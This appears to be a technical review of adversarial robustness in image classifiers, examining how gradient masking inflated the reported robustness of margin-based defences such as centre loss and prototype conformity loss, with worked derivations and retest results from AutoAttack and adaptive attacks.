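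On 500 CIFAR-10 images, an 18-layer network with this denoising front end had 91% clean accuracy and 88% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy to 75%, while Square, its gradient-free attack, lowered it to 1%. Because the denoiser hardly changed the image, Boytsov and colleagues could also attack the combined model using gradients from the original classifier alone, which lowered accuracy to 0%.

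They looked for numerical faults and found none, so reading the code or checking for zero gradients would not have exposed the problem. They did not run the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the gradient attacks that failed included one using the DLR loss and FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses a similar loss and also searches for a small perturbation, so it would probably have performed poorly too.

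The full AutoAttack can also miss this kind of masking. In another experiment, Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the front ends, and chose one at random for each prediction. The ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under an AutoAttack suite for randomised models with the Square attack added. Adversarial examples made on the classifiers without their front ends reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%.

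### Why masking has to be shown for each defence

All this is good reason to distrust a high Carlini-Wagner score, but it is much weaker evidence that any particular defence masks its gradients, because many defences pass the same tests. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscation in two of the nine defences they examined, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and could not reduce the robustness that either paper claimed. Eleven of the 17 defences that Ma and colleagues examined lost less than 2 points under Margin Decomposition. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to more than 10 points below the published figure for 13 of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested.

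None of these samples is random, so the proportions are a poor guide to how the next defence will perform. The 17 defences all use adversarial training, which researchers already considered the most reliable approach, so a critic could reasonably expect more failures among defences that rely only on a new loss.

Signs of masking also don't prove by themselves that a defence's gains come from masking. The defence MART has a higher imbalance ratio than sensible adversarial training, but it was about 11 points more robust under Margin Decomposition, which lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points. Ma and colleagues explain that the ratio describes the gradients at the start of an attack and can fall as the attack proceeds, and they warn against using it to rank defences.

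A defence can mask gradients and still provide real robustness. Feature scattering scored 69.56% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 36.65% under AutoAttack. About 33 points of the first score were illusory, but an undefended network would have scored close to zero under either attack. Calling the defence "masked" without measuring the remaining accuracy would hide a substantial gain from adversarial training.

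A critic who says that a score is inflated has to find adversarial examples that the first attack missed, on the same model and within the same budget. A critic who attributes the inflation to masking also has to rule out that the first attack was too short or badly tuned, for instance by changing only the loss or only the way the gradient is computed. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas a defender must show that no attack can succeed. This justifies withholding belief in a claim of robustness, but the claim that a defence works by masking also needs evidence.

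## Does separation between class features mean distance in the input?

In both explanations, losses such as prototype conformity move the classes apart in feature space. The explanations differ on whether an attacker must then change the pixels more, which depends on how far a change in the pixels moves the features.

### From a feature margin to an input margin

Take a classifier that assigns an image to the class with the nearest centre in feature space. Let $d_1$ be the distance from the image's features to the nearest centre and $d_2$ the distance to the second nearest. Suppose the feature map $h$ is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that

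$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\| \leq L\,\|\delta\|$$

A perturbation of size $r$ then moves the features by at most $Lr$. The distance to the nearest centre grows to at most $d_1 + Lr$, and the distance to any other centre falls to no less than $d_2 - Lr$. The label can't change while the first is smaller than the second, so the image is safe from every perturbation with

$$r < \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2L}$$

Khan and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If a classifier tolerates any movement up to $\epsilon$ in feature space, the whole network tolerates any perturbation up to $\epsilon/L$ in the input. For a nearest-centre classifier, $\epsilon$ is $(d_2 - d_1)/2$.

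With $d_1 = 1$, $d_2 = 5$ and $L = 10$, the guaranteed distance is 0.2. Scaling the whole feature space by two doubles all three values, so the guaranteed distance is still 0.2. Compactness and separation increase this distance only if $L$ grows by a smaller factor than $d_2 - d_1$.

The guarantee $D/(2L)$ also has an upper limit. Consider two images from different classes, a distance $s$ apart in the input, whose features lie exactly on their class centres, a distance $D$ apart. Then $L$ is at least $D/s$, so the guarantee is at most $s/2$, however large the loss makes $D$.

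A small guaranteed distance $(d_2-d_1)/(2L)$ doesn't prove that an image is fragile, because $L$ describes the steepest part of the feature map and the attacker's path may not cross it.

The same reasoning applies to logits. If $L_j$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f_y - f_j$, no perturbation smaller than the minimum over $j$ of $(f_y - f_j)/L_j$ can change the label. The main theorem of *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) has this form. If we know only a constant $L$ for the whole vector of logits, the difference between two logits can change by up to $\sqrt{2}L$ per unit of $L_2$ distance, so guaranteeing robustness to perturbations of $L_2$ norm up to $c$ requires a logit margin above $\sqrt{2}Lc$. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a method by Tsuzuku and colleagues that builds such a requirement into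 training.

For prototype conformity loss, the second proposition of Mustafa and colleagues requires class features to be separated by more than $2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ bounds how far an attacker can move the features. We can relate $\lambda$ to the attacker's input budget $\epsilon$ if the feature map is $L$-Lipschitz. Then $\lambda$ is at most $L\epsilon$, so a separation of $m$ is enough for any budget below $m/(2L)$. The loss does not directly stop $L$ from growing along with $m$.

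Adding PGD adversarial training limits how far the features move, because the loss then pulls the features of perturbed images toward the prototypes too. That could explain why the combination did much better under PGD attack than the loss alone, though adversarial training would probably have helped anyway.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a linear classifier with inputs $a$ and $b$ has a logit gap of $3a + 4b$ between its two classes. At the point $(1, 1)$ the gap is 7. The gradient of the gap is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the gap falls by at most 5 per unit of distance. The $L_2$ input margin is therefore $7/5 = 1.4$, and the nearest boundary point is $(0.16, -0.12)$.

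Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the gap between the classes to 700 and the slope to 500, but the input margin is still 1.4 and the nearest boundary point is the same. The attacker therefore still needs a perturbation of the same size. An attack using cross-entropy now fails because its gradient rounds to zero, but the Carlini-Wagner attack still works.

An example that also stops the Carlini-Wagner attack needs saturation before the logits. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, positive in one class and negative in the other, and the only feature is $h(x) = \tanh(kx)$. The logits are linear in $h$, and the boundary is at $x = 0$ for every positive $k$, so an image at $x = 0.1$ always has an input margin of 0.1.

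Suppose the positive class contains images between 0.05 and 0.15. With $k = 1$, their features run from 0.050 to 0.149. With $k = 1000$, these features all round to exactly 1, and the features of the matching negative images round to $-1$. The classes are then perfectly compact by any of the usual measures. But the slope at $x = 0.1$ is about $4000 e^{-200}$, or $5 \times 10^{-84}$, which rounds to zero.

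The table shows the results for an image at $0.1$. The guaranteed distance uses class centres at the features of $0.1$ and $-0.1$. The straight-line estimate divides the feature by its slope, as if the slope stayed constant up to the boundary.

| $k$ | Feature | Slope at 0.1 | Guaranteed distance | Straight-line estimate | True input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.99 | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.1 |
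| 10 | 0.762 | 4.20 | 0.076 | 0.181 | 0.1 |
| 1000 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | infinite | 0.1 |

At $k = 1000$, the penalty in the Carlini-Wagner attack has no gradient for any constant $c$. The attack stays at 0.1 and fails to find an adversarial example, even though one lies just past zero and the attack has no distance limit. A single change to the network has made the classes compact and masked the gradient without moving the boundary.

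No adversarial example can exist where the features are constant, so flat features are not a weakness in themselves. The network with $k = 1000$ is exactly as robust as the one with $k = 1$. The flatness only makes it harder to find where the safe region ends. An attacker could find the edge for a single input by trying a few points on each side, but with thousands of pixels there are too many directions to try.

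The example proves that compactness and masking can have the same cause. It doesn't show that any published loss produces both. Many networks use units that don't saturate the way tanh does, and a loss may keep features compact on training images without flattening the feature map around those images.

### CLEVER and Goodfellow's objection

If robustness depends on the ratio of margin to slope, an evaluator could try to measure the slope instead of running an attack. This is the idea behind the CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Exact Lipschitz constants are too expensive to compute for large networks, so CLEVER estimates them from random samples:

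1. For a rival class $j$, draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image.
2. Compute the length of the gradient of $f_y - f_j$ at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times and fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima that have a finite upper limit, to the 500 values.
4. Take that upper limit as the slope and divide the logit gap at the image by it.

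The score is the smallest result over all rival classes, capped at the sampling radius of 5. The scale of the logits cancels out, so CLEVER would give 1.4 for both versions of the linear classifier above.

On CIFAR-10, defensive distillation raised the mean untargeted $L_2$ CLEVER score from 0.072 to 0.130 and the mean distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack from 0.195 to 0.285. Weng and colleagues conclude that distillation made the network more resilient. Carlini and Wagner's own CIFAR-10 distances also rose with distillation. The larger logits can't directly explain the increase in CLEVER, so if CLEVER is reliable, a modest real gain on CIFAR-10 seems more likely than the attack distances alone would suggest.

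CLEVER is supposed to estimate a lower bound on the input margin, so its score should never exceed the distance to an adversarial example that an attack has found, but sometimes it does. On an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, whose outputs stop growing above a cap, the mean score for the least likely class was 3.31, but the Carlini-Wagner attack reached that class at a mean distance of 2.35. A unit's output is flat above its cap, like tanh at large inputs, which may be why CLEVER's samples missed the steep parts of the function. Saturation can't explain every case, because a small CIFAR-10 network without capped units scored 0.599 for the second most likely class, while the attack distance was only 0.262. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the score exceeded the $L_2$ attack distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target, though usually by little.

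Goodfellow argued that gradient masking inflates CLEVER scores just as it inflates robustness measured with attacks. With his staircase function in front of the network, every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER scores the network as if it were constant. Because a staircase isn't Lipschitz continuous and so falls outside CLEVER's theory, Goodfellow then replaced the vertical jumps with steep ramps. This function is Lipschitz continuous, but narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling one arbitrarily small. He added that rounding in saturated units could have the same effect by accident, and that a user who gets a high score would have no warning of it.

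Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score uses logits, which avoids a saturated softmax, and samples many points, which should help it escape a small masked region. They use Athalye and colleagues' BPDA for steps without a useful derivative. They tested this approach on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. For the second most likely class, the mean score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with reduced colour depth and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking did not inflate the score.

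This answers the staircase example, where the evaluator knows which component to replace, but it helps less with masking that arises in training. Suppose the tanh network has CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values and its feature depends only on position along a single direction. Suppose also that an image lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A random point in a ball of radius 5 around the image typically moves only about $5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.09$ along that direction. Practically none of CLEVER's 512,000 samples would come close to the boundary, every computed gradient would be zero, and the score would be 5 for an image with an input margin of 1. Nothing in the computation has failed, so BPDA helps only if someone realises that the tanh is the problem.

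### Training for distance in the input

Some defences try to enlarge the input margin itself. The approach that needs the least computation uses the straight-line estimate, which is the logit gap divided by the length of its gradient. Elsayed and colleagues built on this estimate in 2018 when they proposed large-margin training for deep networks, and *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) compares more recent methods that add a margin term to the usual loss. Ding and colleagues object that such local information often gives an inaccurate margin. The tanh example supports their objection. As $k$ increases, the estimate rises from 0.101 to infinity, so training that rewards a high estimate could reward saturation.

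#### Lipschitz-constrained prototype classifiers

Another approach is to hold $L$ down while separating the classes. Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training image $x_i$ to get a neighbour $x_i'$, and penalise the network when the features move too far:

$$\sum_i \max\Big(0,\ \|h(x_i) - h(x_i')\|^2 - L^2\,\|x_i - x_i'\|^2\Big)$$

They then freeze the network and fit one prototype per class. On MNIST, the constrained version kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20, while the unconstrained networks fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, the mean Carlini-Wagner distance did not change.

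Two features of the method could explain the CIFAR-10 result. The first, which Khan and colleagues point out, is that a lower $L$ shrinks distances throughout the feature space, including the margin between prototypes. The guaranteed distance depends on the ratio of that margin to $L$, so lowering $L$ does not necessarily increase it.

The other is that training did not enforce the constraint very well. The target was $L = 0.032$, but 95% of the sampled pairs on CIFAR-10 exceeded it, and the features moved on average by 0.081 times the change in the input. On MNIST, 25% exceeded it, and the average was 0.028. These averages come from random directions, while an attacker looks for the steepest one. For a linear function of 3,072 inputs, the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1/55 of the steepest slope, so a small average is compatible with a large $L$. A heavier penalty lowered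 the CIFAR-10 average to 0.034, but clean accuracy fell to 67%, compared with 78% under the lightest penalty.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* has a similar gap between theory and training. Its theorem concerns the steepest slope of the logits, while its loss penalizes the average change in the softmax probabilities under random perturbations. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the probabilities constant almost everywhere, which can lower that loss without changing the input margin.

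If the prototypes are images and the classifier compares raw pixels, the feature map is the identity and $L$ is exactly 1. Half of $d_2 - d_1$ is then a proven lower bound on the input margin, and no attack is needed. Khan and colleagues cite work by Voráček and Hein, whose prototype classifier had the best certified $L_2$ robustness on MNIST among deterministic methods. But pixel distances reflect content poorly in more varied images, so most prototype classifiers use a deep network and lose the guarantee.

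#### Max-margin adversarial training

MMA, the method of Ding and colleagues, avoids feature space and works on the input margin directly. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max\big(0,\ d_{\max} - d_{\text{in}}(x_i)\big) + \beta \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} L(x_j, y_j)$$

For correctly classified images, training enlarges the input margin until it reaches $d_{\max}$. For misclassified images, it lowers the ordinary loss.

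The input margin has no simple formula to differentiate because it is the solution of a search. Ding and colleagues prove that training can still enlarge it by lowering the margin loss at the nearest point on the boundary. In the linear example, the gap is zero at that point, $(0.16, -0.12)$. If an update raises the gap there to 0.5 and leaves the slope at 5, the boundary moves 0.1 further away. In practice, MMA runs PGD and then searches along a line for the point where the label changes. It lowers the cross-entropy loss there instead of the margin loss, whose gradient Ding and colleagues found to be unstable.

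Each image therefore gets its own perturbation size, whereas standard adversarial training uses the same $\epsilon$ for all images. Ding and colleagues show that when $\epsilon$ is smaller than an image's margin, standard adversarial training raises a lower bound on that margin. When $\epsilon$ is larger, it raises only an upper bound, so the margin may not grow.

MMA also doesn't reward the tricks in the two worked examples. The logit gap is zero at the boundary, so multiplying it by 100 has no effect there. Similarly, $\tanh(kx)$ is zero at the boundary for every $k$. But MMA must find the boundary with a gradient attack. If masking arises for some other reason, the search overestimates the margin and training stops enlarging it. Stronger attacks later lowered MMA's measured accuracy, though most of it remained.

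### Does feature geometry predict robustness?

The derivation shows how an argument from separation could fail. Experiments on trained networks are needed to find out how often it does.

#### Neural collapse

When training continues long after a classifier fits every training image, its last hidden layer often approaches neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point and the class centres spread out as evenly as possible. With ten classes, every pair of centres is about 96 degrees apart, measured from their common mean. Pang and colleagues fixed their class centres in this arrangement.

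Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether collapsed networks are robust. They trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and measured collapse on clean images, images with random noise, and images perturbed by ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

The ordinary networks collapsed, and PGD still reduced their accuracy to zero. Targeted attacks succeeded every time. The features of a perturbed image ended up close to the direction of another class's centre rather than in the empty space between classes, which Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". This counts against Mustafa and colleagues' view that adversarial examples come mainly from classes lying close together, because the classes in these networks were almost as well separated as the geometry allows.

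Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely affected the collapse, so the higher accuracy under noise that Pang and colleagues reported is weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed.

Networks with standard adversarial training collapsed too, and the features of perturbed images gathered around the same centres as those of clean images. However, networks trained with TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images, resisted attacks without collapsing. Their measures of collapse were about ten times higher, and higher values mean less collapse. So collapse in the last layer is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

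These measurements are from training images, and Su and colleagues found that ordinary networks don't collapse on test images. Margin losses might still provide robustness if the compactness extends to new images, or to earlier layers, where Mustafa and colleagues also applied their loss. The second idea has a little support, because classifiers that used the class centres of early layers kept about 40% accuracy on the adversarial examples. But the attack had targeted the full network, not those classifiers, so their accuracy under a direct attack could be much lower.

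*CÆNL* (2026) cites Su and colleagues for the view that robustness doesn't follow from compact features and has to be tested separately, but *CCAR* (2026) argues that a different kind of collapse would help. *CCAR* trains each class to use its own block of features and argues that the nearly empty regions between blocks absorb adversarial perturbations. That is possible, but a feature that doesn't respond to a perturbation also provides no gradient, so absorption and gradient masking could look the same until someone tries an attack that doesn't rely on that gradient.

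#### Logit margins and input margins in robust networks

Ngnawé and colleagues provide the best evidence that the margins can agree. They used the FAB attack to estimate the input margin of all 10,000 test images on each of 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the ranking of images by input margin with the ranking by logit margin. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

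For 30 of the 32 networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85. At a correlation of 0.75, the two margins put two randomly chosen images in the same order of distance from the boundary about seven times in eight. So within most of these networks, a larger logit margin usually means a larger input margin.

The two exceptions were a CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, with a correlation of 0.28, and one by Xu and colleagues (2023), with 0.43. Both training methods are designed to enlarge the input margin directly. The second network was also among the most robust in the sample, with 63.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with standard adversarial training had 36.9% accuracy and a correlation of 0.75. Overall, the strength of the correlation did not depend on robust accuracy. A low Lipschitz constant would not ensure a strong correlation either, because it only limits how large the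 logit margin can be at a given input margin.

The features still contained some of the lost information about the input margin. When Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict that margin from the last hidden layer, the correlation rose to 0.57 for the MMA network and 0.62 for the other.

The study's correlations compare images within one network, so they can't test whether a network with better separated classes has larger input margins than another, as margin-based defences require. Multiplying a network's logits by 100 makes its logit margins a hundred times larger without changing its input margins or its ranking of images, so two networks could differ this much and both have a correlation of 0.8. All 32 networks had also been trained on adversarial examples, which limits how far an attacker can move the features, whereas training only to separate the classes does not.

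#### Adding a feature margin to a Lipschitz constraint

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* comes closer to the comparison that is needed. It trains the same architecture in the ordinary way, with a penalty that controls the Lipschitz constant, and with that penalty plus a term that enlarges the feature margin. The paper estimates input margins from random gradient samples, much as CLEVER does, and measures accuracy under 1,000 steps of $L_2$ PGD. These are the results for a convolutional network on MNIST:

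| Training | Mean estimated input margin | Accuracy at budget 1.0 | Accuracy at budget 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.01 | 90.48% | 87.52% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 1.34 | 87.83% | 26.96% |
| Lipschitz penalty and feature margin | 1.40 | 97.60% | 97.33% |

Adding the feature margin raised the estimated input margin by about 4%, but accuracy at the larger budget by 70 points. If 97% of images really had an input margin above 2, the mean would be at least 1.9. The estimates are meant to be lower bounds, so they could be too low. But the ordinary network's 87.52% accuracy also implies a mean that looks too high, about 1.75 or more. When Weng and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on an ordinary network of the same architecture, it found adversarial examples at a mean distance of 1.50.

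The two networks were trained separately, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that PGD failed on many images with small margins. The network with the added feature margin also has suspicious results, since its accuracy hardly falls when the budget doubles. More steps made little difference, so the attack probably wasn't too short. Saturated cross-entropy gradients would explain the results, but the paper doesn't test for them.

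On CIFAR-10, the same addition had a more believable effect on the convolutional network. The mean estimated margin rose from 0.26 to 0.31, and accuracy at a budget of 0.4 rose from 32.54% to 38.65%. But the ordinary network was 36.27% accurate at that budget, with a mean estimated margin of only 0.09.

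## What stronger attacks did to margin-based defences

If a defence has moved the class boundaries away from the images, a better attack should lower its robust accuracy only a little, leaving most of its gain over an undefended network. Two studies from 2020 let us check this. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on dozens of published models. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed a separate attack for each of thirteen defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them.

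These are Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results for margin-based defences at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training for comparison. The cross-entropy and gradient-free attacks are two of AutoAttack's four components.

| Defence | Clean | Claimed | Cross-entropy attack alone | Gradient-free attack alone | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
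| Prototype conformity loss | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 33.91% | 0.28% |
| Centre loss with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.48% |
| MMA | 84.36% | 47.18% | 50.12% | 55.53% | 41.44% |
| Metric learning with adversarial training | 86.21% | 50.03% | 49.65% | 56.98% | 47.41% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

Centre loss and prototype conformity loss both ended near zero, but the attacks in the original papers had failed for different reasons.

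### Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Tramèr and colleagues first looked at the logits of a network trained with centre loss. The highest was usually near 0 and the rest were near $-200$. The loss's design explains these values if each logit is minus the squared distance from the image's features to a class centre. They write the distance without the square, but only the squared distance fits. The centres are 14.9 apart, so an image whose features lie on the correct centre has a logit of 0 for its own class and about $-222$ for every other. With gaps that large, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

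The tanh example showed that a single change to a network could both make its classes compact and mask its gradients. Centre loss also makes classes compact, and it masks the gradients from any attack that uses the softmax. As training brings the features closer to their centres, the logits approach 0 and $-222$.

Defensive distillation had produced similar logits, and dividing them by a constant had been enough to break it. Here, the same trick lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then ignored the softmax and attacked the features directly. For each wrong class $j$ in turn, they minimised

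$$\|h(x) - \mu_j^*\|_2^2$$

which pulls the image's features towards that class's centre. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

Pang and colleagues had nearly found this attack. Their published paper describes several adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the original evaluation included none. One of these, a targeted PGD attack, minimises the same distance, but accuracy was still 26.6% after 50 steps. It apparently targeted one wrong class per image, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tried all nine. Pang and colleagues also reported targeted and untargeted results separately, although Athalye and colleagues had recommended taking the most successful attack for each image.

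Their untargeted PGD had a worse problem. It maximised the distance from the features to the true centre, which can grow without changing the label. If the attack moves the features from $\mu_y^*$ to $2\mu_y^*$, directly away from the origin, they end up 10 units from the true centre but more than 23 from any other, so the prediction is still correct. Moving them just past the midpoint between two centres, which is only about 7.5 units from each, would have changed the label with a lower loss. The gradient of this loss is also zero when the features lie exactly on the true centre, so for a very compact class the first step depends on the small remaining offset.

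This flaw also undermines the check for gradient masking that Pang and colleagues ran with SPSA. They took its agreement with ten-step PGD as evidence that their gradients were sound. SPSA can get around a bad gradient, but it still optimises the loss it is given, and both attacks used the distance from the true centre as their loss.

Croce and Hein tested a larger, 110-layer version. In AutoAttack, the cross-entropy attack left 89.48% accuracy and the attack using the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss left 0.00%. That comparison changes more than the loss, because the DLR attack also aims at nine wrong classes in turn. Their appendix has a cleaner comparison, with 100 steps and five restarts of untargeted PGD in every case. The step sizes are fractions or multiples of the budget $\epsilon$:

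| Loss | Step size | Centre loss | Prototype conformity loss | Standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $\epsilon/10$ | 85.72% | 17.04% | 44.93% |
| Cross-entropy | $\epsilon/4$ | 85.73% | 13.79% | 44.83% |
| Cross-entropy | $2\epsilon$ | 85.67% | 4.39% | 46.46% |
| Margin loss | $\epsilon/10$ | 1.88% | 18.27% | 45.98% |
| Margin loss | $\epsilon/4$ | 0.54% | 14.75% | 45.82% |
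| Margin loss | $2\epsilon$ | 1.42% | 4.42% | 47.47% |

For the centre loss network, a twentyfold change in step size made almost no difference under cross-entropy, while switching to the margin loss lowered accuracy by about 84 points. A larger input margin can't explain this because it would have stopped both attacks, and a lack of steps can't explain it because both attacks took the same number. The gradient-free attack uses only the network's outputs, yet it lowered accuracy 54 points further than the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack, which had full access to the gradients. We would expect this if those gradients were useless.

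However, the gradient-free attack alone would not have shown that the defence was weaker than claimed, because it left accuracy at 35.82%, above the 31.4% that Pang and colleagues had claimed.

The margin loss that broke this network comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Pang and colleagues had already used it to measure their Carlini-Wagner distances, but they ran PGD at a fixed budget with their own loss instead. Their mean untargeted distance of 0.17 was therefore probably close to the truth, while the 24.8% PGD accuracy at 8/255 that seemed to conflict with it was misleading.

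### Prototype conformity loss

The prototype conformity network did not show the pattern seen with centre loss in the same tests. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss made PGD slightly less effective at every step size, so a saturated softmax explains none of the original result. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone reduced accuracy to 8.16%, while the gradient-free attack was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 33.91%.

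A simpler explanation is that the original attack was too weak. Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps of $\epsilon/10$, so no pixel could move more than $\epsilon$ from its starting point. But PGD starts each pixel at a random point in the allowed range, which runs from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$ around its original value. A pixel that starts at $-\epsilon$ can get no closer to $+\epsilon$ than its original value. A pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the range only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

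The same settings had inflated the results of a defence that trains an ensemble of diverse networks. Tramèr and colleagues cut its accuracy from 48% to 26% just by tripling the step size. With 50 steps, accuracy fell to 20%, and with 250 steps, it fell to 10%. They had found nothing in the training loss that seemed likely to mask gradients.

Mustafa and colleagues reported 27.2% accuracy under PGD for prototype conformity loss. A longer PGD attack, with 100 steps of the original relative size and five restarts, reduced this to 17.04%. Using steps of $\epsilon/4$, an ordinary choice, reduced it to 13.79%, about half the reported figure.

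This comparison is approximate. Croce and Hein used a slightly larger budget, 8/255 instead of 0.03, and the released model's clean accuracy of 89.16% matches none of the results in the original paper. The claimed 32.32% does not appear in the paper's tables either. It is closest to the 32.6% that Mustafa and colleagues reported under the basic iterative method for the model without adversarial training. Croce and Hein therefore probably tested that version.

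Weak settings explain only part of the drop. Increasing the step size from $\epsilon/4$ to $2\epsilon$ removed another 9 points. Steps this large move every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one edge of the budget or the other, so the attack tries only extreme perturbations. On the network with standard adversarial training, large steps worked slightly worse than small ones. Croce and Hein suggest that when large steps work better, the defence has probably distorted the loss surface, and they liken the attack to an informed random search.

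So masking probably played a part here too, but a smaller one. Running ordinary PGD for longer accounts for roughly half of the fall, large steps account for about 9 points, and AutoAttack's combination of methods removed the last 4. Exactly how much of the fall to attribute to masking depends on whether a badly chosen step size is a fault of the attack or of the loss surface that made it a bad choice. Either way, almost no robustness remained at this budget for a larger margin to explain.

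Mustafa and colleagues could not have detected this with the checks they ran. They compared iterative attacks with FGSM and white-box attacks with black-box ones, and these comparisons can all give the expected results even when the iterative white-box attack runs for too few iterations.

The retest also changes how we should interpret their Carlini-Wagner score of 37.3%. AutoAttack found adversarial examples within 8/255, and so within an $L_2$ distance of 1.74, for almost every image that the released model classified correctly. If that model resembles the one in the paper, the Carlini-Wagner attack missed examples that existed, although Mustafa and colleagues stated no limit on its distance. Their choice of $c = 0.1$ or the irregular loss surface could explain this. Rerunning the attack with a search over $c$ would help to separate these explanations, but Croce and Hein did not do so.

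### What survived, and whether compactness helped

In the $L_\infty$ test, the accuracy of standard adversarial training fell 3 points under AutoAttack, from 47.04% to 44.04%. MMA, which tries to enlarge the input margin itself, lost nearly 6 points and ended at 41.44%. MMA used a smaller network, so its lower score doesn't show that it is worse than standard adversarial training. A version of MMA trained for $L_2$ robustness barely changed, from 66.18% to 66.09% at a budget of 0.5.

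Centre loss combined with adversarial training lost more than 11 points but kept 43.48%. The method appears twice in Croce and Hein's results because, according to their appendix, they tested it with and without adversarial training. The 32-layer network with 80.89% clean accuracy must be the adversarially trained version.

Pang and colleagues report 81.8% clean accuracy and 55.0% robust accuracy for adversarial training with centre loss, and 80.9% and 53.9% with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein's clean accuracy for this model matches the cross-entropy network, but the claimed robust accuracy they list matches the centre loss network.

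The attack results suggest that they tested the network trained with centre loss. Its accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy was about 56%, higher than Pang and colleagues had reported for the network trained with cross-entropy under a shorter attack. Accuracy was 13.6 points higher under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack than under its DLR attack, while the difference for Mądry and colleagues' network was only half a point. The gradient-free attack was again stronger than the cross-entropy attack, this time leaving accuracy 7 points lower. Adversarial training had evidently not removed the masking.

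In the original results for this pair of networks, adding centre loss to adversarial training raised accuracy under 50 steps of PGD from 53.9% to 55.0%. AutoAttack later cut the centre-loss network's accuracy to 43.48%, a drop of 11.5 points that far exceeds the 1.1-point gain. Croce and Hein did not test the matching cross-entropy network, so there is no direct comparison under AutoAttack. That network would have to lose more than 10 points for centre loss to come out ahead, and Mądry and colleagues' network lost 3. Centre loss therefore more likely lowered robust accuracy than raised it, though Mądry and colleagues' network has a different architecture.

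Centre loss did somewhat better when measured by Carlini-Wagner distances. For the same pair of networks, the mean untargeted distance rose from 0.68 with cross-entropy to 0.73 with centre loss. In a second pair, trained on targeted adversarial examples, it rose from 0.63 to 0.85. Centre loss may therefore have enlarged the $L_2$ input margin a little.

The second pair also showed a much larger difference under PGD, but it looks wrong. When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy fell from 47.8% to 16.0% with cross-entropy but only from 53.5% to 45.1% with centre loss. PGD attacked the centre loss network using the distance from the true centre, so that network's accuracy probably fell less because the attack was ineffective.

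The best support for combining separation with adversarial training comes from the metric learning defence of Mao and colleagues, which trains the distances between features to reflect class membership. It kept 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.4 points more than standard adversarial training on the same architecture. But different people trained the two networks, and other changes to adversarial training gained more. TRADES, for example, kept 53.08% on that architecture at almost the same perturbation budget. Su and colleagues had found that networks trained with TRADES do not develop collapsed features, so its extra robustness doesn't seem to come from compactness in the last layer.

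Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone. They attribute this to the defence weakening the attack used in training, so the network never learns to resist a strong one.

### Other compactness defences

Croce and Hein also retested a defence by Taghanaki and colleagues that remaps a network's features so that the classes separate more cleanly. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, its accuracy fell from a claimed 64.25% to 0.00%. As with the centre-loss defence, the attack's loss function mattered most. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at about 20% at every step size, while PGD with the margin loss always reduced it to 0.00%. Croce and Hein had to retrain this model using the authors' code, so the result is for a reproduction.

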